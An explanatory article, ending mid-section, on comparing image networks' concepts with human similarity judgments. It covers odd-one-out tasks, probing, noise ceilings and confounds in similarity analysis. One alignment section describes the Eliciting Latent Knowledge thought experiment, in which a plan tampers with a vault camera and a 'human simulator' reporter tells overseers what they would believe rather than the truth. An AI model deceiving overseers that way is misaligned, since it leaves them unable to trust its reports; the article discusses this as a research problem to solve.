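# Do neural networks divide the visual world into the same concepts as people?

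## What does it mean for a network to divide the visual world differently from people?

An image model is a neural network that turns a picture into numbers, which software can then use to label the picture, describe it or find others like it. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers compare such models with people to learn whether both sort the visible world into the same kinds of thing. Lizards show how the two can come apart. People put a lizard with the other animals. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, looked inside a standard image classifier, a network that assigns photographs to named categories. They found lizards close to some plants and fruits, owing to similar textures, colours or backgrounds. (Further training on human-like judgments moved the lizards back to the animals.)

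A classifier can still name lizards correctly. Its training penalises wrong names, and the simplest scoring rule penalises them all equally. Under that rule, mistaking a leopard for an elephant is no worse than mistaking it for a cheetah, an example from *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023). The scoring therefore doesn't directly reward a network for keeping lizards nearer to snakes than to figs. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives a similar example of a system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but may miss what a car has in common with an airplane.

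### Concepts, representations and layers

In these comparisons, a concept is a way of grouping things so that a person or a network treats some alike and others differently. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, so Freiesleben describes what they do instead. A concept applies to some things and not to others, and whoever has learned it can use it. For example, a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. She may also have only part of the concept and make mistakes with negative numbers.

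A network can use the same word as people without having the same concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites a network that learned to attach the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Its answers would have looked fine on most of those photographs.

To find a network's concepts, researchers look at its representations. A network consists of simple units stacked in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes the total through a fixed function. A picture's representation at a given layer is the list of numbers that layer outputs for it. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Pictures of two sheep should be close together in that space, and pictures of a sheep and a cake far apart. The lizards were close to the fruit in this sense.

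Each layer arranges the points differently, so "the network's representation" is ambiguous unless it refers to a specific layer. The layer that best matches people varies markedly between models, according to *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026).

An arrangement of points is not enough to show that a network represents a concept. Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent one. The part must become active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or change what the concept contributes to the model's predictions. The closeness of lizards to fruit meets neither condition by itself. It is evidence of how the classifier groups things, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses that grouping.

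In alignment research, an ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or system uses to model the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when a system's internal concepts do not correspond to the ones people use for the same world.

### Likeness, objects and edges

A network can identify cats as people do and still differ from them in which things it treats as alike. Lampinen and Greff show a fox, a starfish and a cat, and ask which is the odd one out. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

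People and networks can also differ over what counts as one thing. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit in the grass. The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and every observation the linguist makes will fit all three. Rane and colleagues use this example to argue that a network's fluent use of a word does not establish what the word means. The activity of units inside a network is ambiguous in the same way. A group of units that becomes active for every rabbit in the training pictures may be responding to whole rabbits, to ears, or to fur against grass. To tell these apart, researchers have to find out which patches of the picture the network groups together and compare them with the objects and parts that people pick out.

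Networks and people can also differ on where a category ends. They can agree on every typical wolf but disagree about a husky in the snow. Testing for this difference requires doubtful cases, such as pictures that blend one category into another. The phrase "class boundary" sometimes refers to an easier test. In the class-boundary trials of Muttenthaler and colleagues, two of three pictures come from one category and the third from another, and the task is to pick the odd one out. This tests whether a model keeps labelled categories apart, but provides little evidence of where the boundary between them lies.

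A network can agree with people in one way without agreeing in others. For example, it might pick out a rabbit exactly as a person would but still represent it as more similar to grass than to a horse.

### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. People use human concepts to state what they intend, as in "keep the patient healthy" or "don't break the vase". A goal or safety check stated that way needs something in the model that corresponds to "patient" or "vase".

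Rane and colleagues argue that shared concepts therefore have to come before shared values. Young children judge that a tall thin glass holds more than a short wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. An adult and such a child may both want fair shares of juice and still quarrel over the glasses, because the child does not yet have the concept of volume. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and colleagues, 2023), made the argument formally for inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer infers what someone wants from what they do. An observer who neglects the concepts the person was using can get the person's values systematically wrong.

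The worry predates today's image models. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that scores each state in the agent's model of the world. For example, the goal might be to hold a region of space at some temperature, which the model defines by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces this one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the rule has nothing to score. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

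De Blanc proposed to fix this by translating between the two ontologies. Let $U$ score the states of the old ontology $O_0$, and let $\phi$ map each state of the new ontology $O_1$ to a probability distribution over old states. Then $U \circ \phi$ scores the new states. De Blanc looked for a $\phi$, and a second map in the opposite direction, that would let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state, predicting the result of an action and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the result directly, and both models should expect the same sensor readings.

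In the worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, and then learns that the corridor has five. A simple search matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle position between the two old middle ones, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The goal was preserved only because it concerned an end. If the agent had wanted the second position from the left, the same map would have given the new middle position a score of about one half, and the method provides no way to tell whether that score is right. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and did not expect it to scale to large ontologies. It also requires a list of every state in both models, which a trained network does not come with.

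Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, isolates that last difficulty. It describes a hypothetical agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, chosen because diamond can be precisely defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Programmers who know this definition must still find diamond inside the agent's model. If the model recorded each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of its neighbours, they could count the type-6 objects with four type-6 neighbours. But there is no general rule for calculating the amount of diamond from the workings of an arbitrary program that predicts the agent's sensor readings well.

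Borderline cases are a problem here too. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. The entry compares this with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some, but not all, of the parts that make up a person. Whoever redefines the category in terms of those parts also decides, perhaps without noticing, what to value.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) moves the problem into machine learning. It imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. A plan that tampers with the camera can look very good, but to forecast the false picture, the predictor must somehow register the tampering. The aim is to train a second part, the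 reporter, to read out that information and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases where they already know the answer.

Two different kinds of reporter would pass that training. A direct translator maps the predictor's variables onto human concepts. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in space, the translator looks up which point holds the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two give different answers only when the video fools the person, which is when the answer matters. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the part of this problem where the main challenge is to find how a learned model of the world corresponds to the human one. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes learning that mapping as the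 core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the model's concepts can't be described as finer or coarser versions of human ones.

The vault and the diamond-maker are thought experiments, but researchers can test part of the question with image models, because people can judge the same pictures.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

How hard it is to find human concepts in a network depends on how far the two sets of concepts overlap to begin with. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), proposed that they overlap a good deal, because the world itself favours certain concepts. The hypothesis has three parts:

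- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information relevant to things far away. A gear is a vast number of jostling atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox one needs only its angle of rotation.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learning systems, built in different ways, come to use approximately the same summaries.

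If all three hold, a capable network probably contains something close to the concept "diamond", and it is worth starting to look for it. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan connect the idea to the philosophical debate about natural kinds, which are categories that follow the structure of the world rather than human convention. They add that man-made things such as cars would probably also qualify as natural abstractions. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) makes the more modest proposal that systems converge when they face similar pressures in similar environments, and accepts that a change of architecture or training could undo the agreement.

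Experiments with pictures are more relevant to some of these parts than to others. Abstractability is a claim about physical systems. Wentworth planned to test it by simulating such systems in detail and measuring how much information matters at a distance, which comparisons of people with image models don't do. Similarity judgments bear mostly on convergence, because they show whether two learners, such as a person and a network, arrange the same things in the same way.

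Tests of objects and parts come closest to testing human-compatibility. On Wentworth's account, the summaries describe subsystems of the physical world, and those subsystems are the objects that people recognise. But such a test checks human-compatibility and convergence at once. If a network fails to pick out the rabbit, people's objects may not be the natural ones, or the network may never have learned the natural ones, and we can't tell which from the experiment alone.

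Wentworth also claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. Someone from a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but two people who do have one should not have slightly different versions of it. If so, a network that shares a human concept should also share roughly the same category edges. If tests found a consistent gap between the human edge and the network's, that would be evidence against discreteness or suggest that the network had learned a different concept.

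How a network learned also affects what its agreement with people would prove. Supervised classifiers learn from photographs that people have labeled with category names. Image-text models, such as OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP, learn to match pictures with their captions. Self-supervised models learn without names or captions. Meta's DINO learns to give similar representations to differently cropped and altered views of one picture, while masked autoencoders (MAE) learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture.

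A reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that training on pictures with English captions pushes a network towards English speakers' concepts, whether or not those are natural abstractions. CLIP is trained this way, so its agreement with people is weaker evidence for natural abstractions than the same agreement would be from DINO or a masked autoencoder, which learn without captions. Even those two learn from photographs people chose to take, usually with a recognisable object near the middle.

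## How are human and network judgments of similarity compared?

Researchers usually compare networks with people using an odd-one-out task. People see three pictures, such as a fox, a starfish and a cat, and click on the one that is least like the other two. For a network, researchers work out the choice from how close together its representations of the same three pictures are.

Some researchers compare networks with brain recordings instead of people's similarity judgments. Peterson (2018) argues for using the judgments because they contain detail that isn't explained by activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects.

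### The THINGS judgments

Most of the human answers come from judgments of photographs in THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object chosen to represent the nameable things of American English. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, released 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments of these objects by 12,340 people. The participants, who were online workers, saw three photographs side by side and chose the odd one out. They were asked to focus on the object but were not told what should make one odd. They earned ten cents for every 20 choices and typically spent just under three seconds on each. The researchers discarded about 15% of the choices they had collected, because the workers had answered too fast or too repetitively, or had given several different ages.

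The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the judgments cover less than 0.5% of them. Hebart and colleagues drew the triplets at random, so that each pair of objects appeared about eight times on average, usually with a different third object.

The third object provides context, without which similarity is hard to judge. To say how similar a tomato is to milk, a person must first decide in what respect to compare them and what counts as "very similar". A third object settles much of this. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes an early version of the dataset, gives the example of a tomato, milk and a table. People might put the tomato with the milk, because both are food. If wine replaces the table, they may put the milk with the wine instead. People also don't have to rate similarity on a numerical scale, which they might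 each use differently.

Researchers can still calculate the similarity of objects x and y from these choices. They take all the trials that showed both with some third object and find the share in which people picked the third as the odd one out. *From photos to sketches* calculates similarity this way. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines it as the probability that two images are grouped together across the contexts that different third images provide.

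Three objects drawn at random from 1,854 will rarely be three dogs or three chairs, so most trials depend on broad differences, such as that between an animal and a tool. The THINGS judgments therefore provide a lot of evidence about how people arrange broad categories, but much less about the finer distinctions within them.

### Getting an answer from a network

To put a triplet to a network, researchers feed it the three pictures and record the representation of each at a chosen layer. They then calculate the similarity of each pair. The standard measure is the cosine similarity,

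$$S_{a,b} = \frac{x_a^\top x_b}{\|x_a\|\,\|x_b\|},$$

where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the representations of pictures a and b. It equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The two pictures with the highest similarity form the pair, and the remaining one is the network's odd one out. The network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of human judgments that this procedure matches.

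So far the procedure gives an answer but no degree of confidence. A formula called the softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities. In the version used by Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, the probability that picture a is the odd one out is

$$p(a \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{S_{b,c}/T}}{e^{S_{b,c}/T}+e^{S_{a,c}/T}+e^{S_{a,b}/T}}.$$

The numerator contains the similarity of b and c because the more similar they are, the more likely a is to be the odd one out. A low temperature $T$ puts nearly all the probability on the most likely answer, and a high one spreads it out.

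In an invented example, a network compares three photos: a dog in a living room, a sofa in a similar room, and a fish. The similarity is 0.5 for dog and sofa, because of the indoor background, 0.2 for dog and fish, and 0.1 for fish and sofa. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.1 gives 5, 2 and 1, whose exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7 and add up to 158.5. The probability that the fish is the odd one out is 148.4/158.5, or about 0.94. A person would probably pick the sofa, since the other two are animals, but the network gives the sofa a probability of only about 0.05 and the dog about 0.02.

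At a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give the fish a probability of 0.41, the sofa 0.31 and the dog 0.28. The fish is still the most probable choice, so the temperature doesn't affect accuracy. It matters when researchers want a model's answers to vary as much as people's do, which is why Avitan and Golan set it.

### The noise ceiling

Guessing at random would match 33.3% of the human judgments. The highest possible score is well below 100%, because people disagree with one another. No triplet has a correct choice, as *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) notes in applying the test to image generators. Some triplets are still easy, such as "cat, dog, candelabra", which Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) contrast with the less obvious "knife, table, candelabra" in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*.

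Suppose 30 people judge one triplet, and 20 choose the sofa, seven the fish and three the dog. A model that gives a single answer can agree with at most 20 of the 30. The average of this limit over many triplets is the noise ceiling, the best score a model could be expected to reach given how much people disagree. Avitan and Golan estimated it from 1,000 triplets, each judged by 30 people. For every person and triplet, they checked whether the person's answer matched the majority vote of the other 29, and it did 67.8% of the time.

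Other papers report slightly different ceilings. The 2022 comparison uses 67.22%, from 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. Hebart and colleagues give 68.91% for the original set of triplets and 68.74% and 67.67% for two newer ones. The 2025 paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues uses 66.67%. The estimate depends on which triplets people judged, how many people judged each one and how the researchers calculated it. Most of these figures also have a margin of about one point either way, so a one-point gap between two papers' ceilings means very little. It is more important to compare a network's score with the ceiling, because an accuracy of 50% is about halfway between guessing and the best possible score.

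Hebart and colleagues also showed some people the same triplet twice, 16 to 20 trials apart. These participants repeated their answer 86.34% of the time, so careless clicking can't explain all of the disagreement between people.

### Zero-shot scoring and linear probing

Researchers call a score zero-shot when they use the network's representations unchanged. A low zero-shot score may mean that the network doesn't represent whatever people base their judgments on, or that it does but gives it little weight. In the invented case, the network might well represent that the dog and the fish are both animals, but the background has a larger effect on the cosine.

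Linear probing helps to separate the two. Researchers multiply every representation by a matrix $W$, the same one for all pictures, and calculate similarities from the results: $S_{i,j} = (Wx_i)^\top (Wx_j)$. They choose the $W$ that makes the human choices most probable under the softmax formula, with a penalty on large weights to discourage overfitting:

$$\min_W \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \log p(\text{human choice in trial } s) + \lambda \|W\|^2 .$$

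A matrix that reweights the network's features can shrink the directions that represent the background and stretch the ones that separate animals from furniture. If reweighting greatly improves the match with human similarity judgments on new pictures, the network already contained the relevant information in a form that simple reweighting can extract.

The test pictures have to be new, since $W$ could otherwise have learned about them from other triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore divided the objects, and not just the triplets, into a training set and a test set. As a result, they had to discard most of the 1.46 million judgments they had at the time. With two thirds of the objects in the training set, only about 433,000 triplets consisted entirely of training objects and 54,000 entirely of test objects.

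A probe is very flexible. One version of CLIP represents each picture with 768 numbers, so its $W$ has nearly 590,000 weights, and Avitan and Golan's simulations show that the best-fitting network is often not the one that produced the data. Fitting can also damage parts of the representation that the triplets don't test. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that after an ordinary probe, only 12.2% of 50,000 photographs kept the same nearest neighbour. Adding a term to preserve local neighbourhoods raised this to 76.3% and hardly changed the match with people (60.05% against 60.13%). Two very different arrangements of the fine detail thus fit the human judgments about equally well, as one would expect if random triplets mostly test broad categories.

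### Comparing whole tables of similarity

Odd-one-out accuracy checks one judgment at a time, while representational similarity analysis compares the similarities of all pairs of pictures at once. Researchers make one table of these similarities, called a similarity matrix, for people and another for the network, then correlate the entries of the two tables. Because the tables can use different scales, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how the pairs rank by similarity. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

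In the invented example, the network ranks the pairs dog–sofa, dog–fish, fish–sofa. A person might rank them dog–fish, dog–sofa, fish–sofa. Only the first two pairs are swapped, so the rank correlation is 0.5. Three pairs are far too few for a real analysis, but a set of 118 pictures gives 6,903 pairs.

The human table can come from triplets, a rating task or a multi-arrangement task. In a rating task, people score the similarity of each pair on a numerical scale. In a multi-arrangement task, they move pictures around a screen until the distances reflect how alike the pictures are. Each arrangement yields many comparisons at once, but participants decide for themselves what to sort by. One participant in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* reported arranging the objects by shape, and that person's table resembled those of simple image-processing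 models more than those of the other participants.

Agreement between these tasks is useful because each has its own weaknesses. A probe fitted to THINGS triplets uses no data from people arranging pictures on a screen. If it also improves the match with those arrangements, it captures something about how people see similarity, and not just the habits of online workers doing triplets. The 2023 paper reports this for the large version of CLIP. After the transformation, its rank correlations with three other sets of human judgments rose from 0.26 to 0.69, from 0.36 to 0.64, and from 0.36 to 0.73.

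### The first large comparison

Earlier studies had compared a handful of networks with people on small sets of pictures. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested more than 70 on the THINGS triplets, and checked the results on two multi-arrangement datasets with 20 participants each. The networks ranged from AlexNet, a small and old classifier, to models trained on billions of pictures. Most had learned from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. These are some of the results:

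| Network | What it learned from | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot odd-one-out | After linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| SimCLR | ImageNet pictures without labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| Barlow Twins | ImageNet pictures without labels | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
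| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Pictures with captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labelled pictures | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

How accurately a network named pictures was almost unrelated to how well it matched human similarity judgments. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy was 0.099. AlexNet misclassifies nearly half of ImageNet images, yet its odd-one-out accuracy was 13 points higher than that of ViT-L/16, which is much more accurate on ImageNet.

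To check whether triplets are simply a poor way to test networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues built a second set of triplets from category labels. Each had two pictures from one broad class and one from another. Better classifiers did better on these triplets, with a correlation of 0.70. Networks that classify well are therefore better at separating labelled categories, but this didn't help them match the judgments people make when nobody has told them which categories to use.

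Among networks trained on ImageNet, neither size nor architecture made a noticeable difference. Inception-V1 and NASNet-L, which were trained to the same objective, scored 50.4% and 51.7%, although their designs differ and their ImageNet accuracies are seven points apart. Among vision transformers, the small one did slightly better than the large one. The best performer overall, ViT-G/14, was both very large and trained on far more data, so we can't tell from its score which of the two helped.

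The training objective mattered a good deal. The same ResNet-50, trained on the same labels, scored between 45.8% and 52.8% depending on how training penalised its mistakes. Among the self-supervised networks, SimCLR and another that learned to push different pictures apart did better than Barlow Twins and others that learned only to bring altered copies of the same picture together.

**Training data.** The effect of training data was clearest after probing. ViT-G/14 and the networks trained on captions reached 60 to 61.5%, while none of the ImageNet classifiers in the comparison reached 57%. ViT-G/14 learned from labels covering around 30,000 categories rather than from captions, so variety seems at least as good an explanation as captions. More images alone may not be enough, because the caption-trained networks had nearly the same score even though they had learned from between 400 million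 and 6.6 billion images. EcoSet, another collection of photographs, was designed to produce more human-like networks, but the networks trained on it matched people less well than those trained on ImageNet.

CLIP shows why it helps to report zero-shot and probed scores together. Its smaller ResNet-50 version had a zero-shot score of 52.8%, six points higher than the large version in the table. After probing, the two scores were within a point of each other. The larger network still had all the information that people use to judge similarity, but gave it less weight.

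Muttenthaler and colleagues also sorted the triplets by the property that seemed to decide people's choices. They found that networks matched those choices well when the property related to food or animals, and poorly when it related to sport or royalty.

These results partly conflict with a simple version of the convergence claim in the natural abstraction hypothesis. Networks of very different designs gave similar scores, which fits the claim. But if the world alone determined which concepts a network learns, changing the penalty for mistakes should not have moved the score by seven points. The rise after probing reduces this problem, since it suggests that many of these networks have much of the same information but weight it differently.

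Even the best probed networks stayed about six points below the ceiling. A model called VICE came closer, at about 64%. VICE learns a short list of scores for each object directly from people's choices, without processing any pictures, so it can't predict choices about an object that nobody has judged. Its higher score shows that the human answers had more regularity than the networks had captured.

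### What later work has confirmed or changed

The accuracy of probing has barely improved. The 2025 paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation to a newer foundation model, using a method that also trained the transformation to match people's uncertainty, and reached 61.7%. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) ran the same test on representations of the THINGS objects derived from LLaMA3-70B, a language model trained on text. Their predictions of people's choices also fell short of the ceiling.

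Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including recent commercial ones, on 500 THINGS triplets. The commercial models and the open models that combine vision with language saw a numbered picture of the three objects and answered in words. For the 15 image networks, they used the zero-shot cosine method. The training objective again mattered. CLIP scored highest among the image networks at 49.8%, ahead of DINOv2 at 43.2% and a masked autoencoder at 36.4%.

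In 2022, though, a plain ResNet-50 classifier had beaten the large CLIP on zero-shot scores, while in Athreya and Malladi's comparison it lost to a smaller CLIP by seven points. The choice of layer may partly explain the difference. The 2022 comparison used whichever of a classifier's last two layers matched people better. For ordinary classifiers, that was consistently the final layer, which holds the scores for each category. Athreya and Malladi compared embeddings, the representations that come before those scores.

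Ten of the 23 commercial models, including the smallest, GPT-5-Nano, did better than CLIP. None of the seven open vision-language models did better than the 39% that a program would have scored on this set by always choosing the same position. So a model can contain a vision network that groups objects fairly well and still fail to use that grouping when it answers a question.

These percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones because Athreya and Malladi scored each model against the majority's choice instead of individual answers, which makes higher scores possible. They took the rate at which one person repeats an answer, 86.3%, as the ceiling. That rate is a rough guide to how well a model could match the majority, because a majority's choice is more consistent than one person's answers.

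Other work questions the assumption that two pictures have one fixed similarity. In the network version of the test, a dog and a sofa have a similarity of 0.5 whatever the third picture is. Fixed similarities could still explain why people group milk with a tomato when the third picture is a table, but with wine when the choice is between wine and a tomato. Milk could be closer to wine than to a tomato, and closer to a tomato than to a table. It is harder to explain this way why the same three pictures would get different answers in different circumstances.

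Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, looked for such cases in a dataset where people saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. They treated the central picture as a context and turned the choices into triplets. One triplet has a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With fixed similarities, their model made the dog the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. People who had a deer as the context rejected the canoe, which leaves two pictures with animals in them. Born and colleagues then let the context change the weights, with the similarity

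$$s_{i,j|c} = \tilde{x}_i^\top A_c\, \tilde{x}_j,$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are the adjusted representations of the two pictures and a small trained network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context picture. This raised accuracy by up to 15% over a version without context, and it helped all three of the foundation models they tried.

Some apparent mismatches between people and networks may come from how researchers calculate similarity rather than from different concepts. This can't explain much of the mismatch on THINGS, though, because VICE also gives every pair of objects one fixed similarity and still comes within about three points of the ceiling.

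## What can a high alignment score fail to show?

Random guessing would match a third of people's odd-one-out choices, so a network that matches 60% of them must have captured something about how people judge similarity. But it may have made those choices in a different way than people do, and it may not be more like people than a network that matches 58%.

### Can the test pick out the right network?

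Nobody can check directly whether the best-scoring network is the most human-like, because nobody knows what the human representation looks like. Avitan and Golan got round this by putting networks in the place of the people. They took 20 varied vision models and proceeded as follows:

1. They fitted a linear probe for each network to 4.5 million THINGS judgments, and set the temperature so that the network's answers varied as much as people's do.
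2. They chose one fitted network as the source and used it to generate answers to a new set of random triplets.
3. They treated these artificial answers as the results of an experiment and fitted all 20 networks to them from scratch, including the source.
4. They tested every network on triplets of pictures that the fitting had not used. If the source came first, the method had recovered the right model.

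They ran this 600 times at each of 18 training set sizes, using each network as the source 30 times. Choosing a winner at random would be right 5% of the time. The source won in fewer than 20% of runs with a few thousand training triplets, and in fewer than half with 100,000. The source's win rate levelled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million triplets.

When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, most of them trained on captions, the figure fell to about 70%. Identifying the source's type was not much easier. The winner shared the source's type of training objective (labels, no labels or captions) in 73.7% of runs and its type of architecture in 70.3%, although there were only two types of architecture.

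The mistakes followed a pattern. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP often came first on answers that another network had produced, and four of the 20 networks ranked below second place, on average, on their own answers. Differences in the number of adjustable weights don't seem to explain this. A network with a longer list of numbers gets a larger matrix, and so more weights, but recovery didn't improve when Avitan and Golan cut every network down to the 500 directions in which its representations varied most.

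They found two better explanations. One is that fitting distorts a network's geometry, meaning the distances between its representations of the 1,854 pictures. Fitting moved every network's distances towards those of VICE, the model built directly from people's choices. The distances in networks such as EfficientNet B7 and NASNet-L started far from VICE's and changed a lot, and the method often failed to recover these networks. This probably explains how another network can predict a network's answers better than the network itself does. The answers came from the network's distances after fitting. The second round of fitting started from its original distances and had to reproduce the whole change from a limited set of noisy answers, while a network like CLIP started much closer to the fitted distances.

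The other explanation is effective dimensionality, a measure of how many independent directions a representation really uses. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, then

$$ED = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Four directions with equal variance give an effective dimensionality of 4. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because the second direction adds little. Sources with a higher effective dimensionality after fitting were harder to tell apart from their rivals. This result comes from a regression across the 20 networks, which does not show why it happens.

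Researchers could avoid the distortion by not fitting, but then networks match people much less well. Avitan and Golan tried two compromises. A diagonal matrix can only rescale each number in the representation, while a matrix with ten columns condenses the representation into ten new numbers. The more freedom the fitting had, the better the networks predicted human choices, but the harder it was to identify the source. With a full matrix, the scores of the top several networks on the human data did not differ significantly.

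This weakens some results of the first large comparison more than others. After probing, ViT-G/14 scored less than a point higher than the large CLIP, a gap too small to show which is closer to people. A probed score is better evidence of what a network contains than of how much it resembles people. The 80% figure is probably also optimistic for real experiments, because the source was always among the candidates, and in real experiments the source is the human visual system, which never is.

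### Different features, similar scores

Similarity analysis can mislead even without any fitting. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two imaginary systems. One represents only the overall shape of objects, and the other represents only how their surfaces reflect light. If objects with similar shapes in a set of pictures also reflect light in similar ways, the two systems will produce nearly the same similarity matrix.

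Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a balloon scores 9 for roundness and 9 for gloss, a light bulb 7 and 8, a dog 1 and 1, and a ball of wool 10 and 2. One system registers only roundness and the other only gloss, so the distance between two objects is the difference between their scores:

| Pair | Distance by roundness | Distance by gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon and bulb | 2 | 1 |
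| Bulb and dog | 6 | 7 |
| Balloon and dog | 8 | 8 |
| Balloon and wool | 1 | 7 |
| Bulb and wool | 3 | 6 |

If the test pictures are the balloon, the bulb and the dog, both systems rank the three pairs in the same order, and the rank correlation is a perfect 1. If the ball of wool replaces the dog, the correlation falls to −0.5, although neither system has changed. In the first set, the round objects are also the glossy ones, so roundness and gloss are confounds, meaning that either feature could produce the same result. The ball of wool separates the two features because it is round but not glossy.

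Dujmović and colleagues then produced the effect in real networks. They trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained another on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, in a position that depended on the category. They chose the positions so that categories the first network represented as similar had pixels close together. The second network learned to classify by the pixel alone, and its accuracy fell from perfect to near chance when the pixel was removed. Yet on pictures with the pixel, the two networks' similarity matrices matched about as well as those of two normally trained networks. The match was much worse when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's similarities.

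Dujmović and colleagues got the same result with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, using a small white patch instead of the pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' similarity matrix as well as one trained on natural photographs.

In these experiments the researchers placed the pixels and patches according to the similarities they wanted to imitate, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary collection of photographs. In a final experiment they used only the hierarchy of categories. They placed pixels for animate things closer to one another than to pixels for inanimate things, and pixels for faces closer to one another than to pixels for bodies. The resulting network matched recordings from the human brain as well as a normally trained network did.

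That last experiment is the most relevant to the THINGS judgments, since most random triplets depend on broad categories. Dogs and cats are more like each other than like ships in shape, texture and colour, so a network could use any of these features and still arrange the broad categories roughly as people do. Dujmović and colleagues showed that confounds could explain the published scores, but they don't claim that confounds do. They expect the real confounds in natural photographs to be hard to find.

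A high alignment score on one set of pictures doesn't show that two systems represent the world alike, because their patterns of similarities can match on that set and differ on another. This is true even under what Dujmović and colleagues call holism, the view that a representation is nothing more than a pattern of similarities. Under holism, two systems with the same pattern represent the world alike by definition, whatever features they use, but a match on one set of pictures doesn't establish that the whole pattern is the same.

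### The argument over benchmarks

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, turned the problem of confounds into a general criticism of the field. They criticise Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. They point out that a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, although the two have entirely different mechanisms. A network could likewise predict human responses while working differently from human vision.

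Prediction-based experiments use pictures that differ in many ways at once and give the model one overall score. Controlled experiments change one thing to test a hypothesis. For example, researchers can make a picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant. People call it a cat because they rely mainly on shape. A network's answer gives evidence of whether it also relies mainly on shape, but its average score on ordinary photographs does not.

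Bowers and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the scores themselves:

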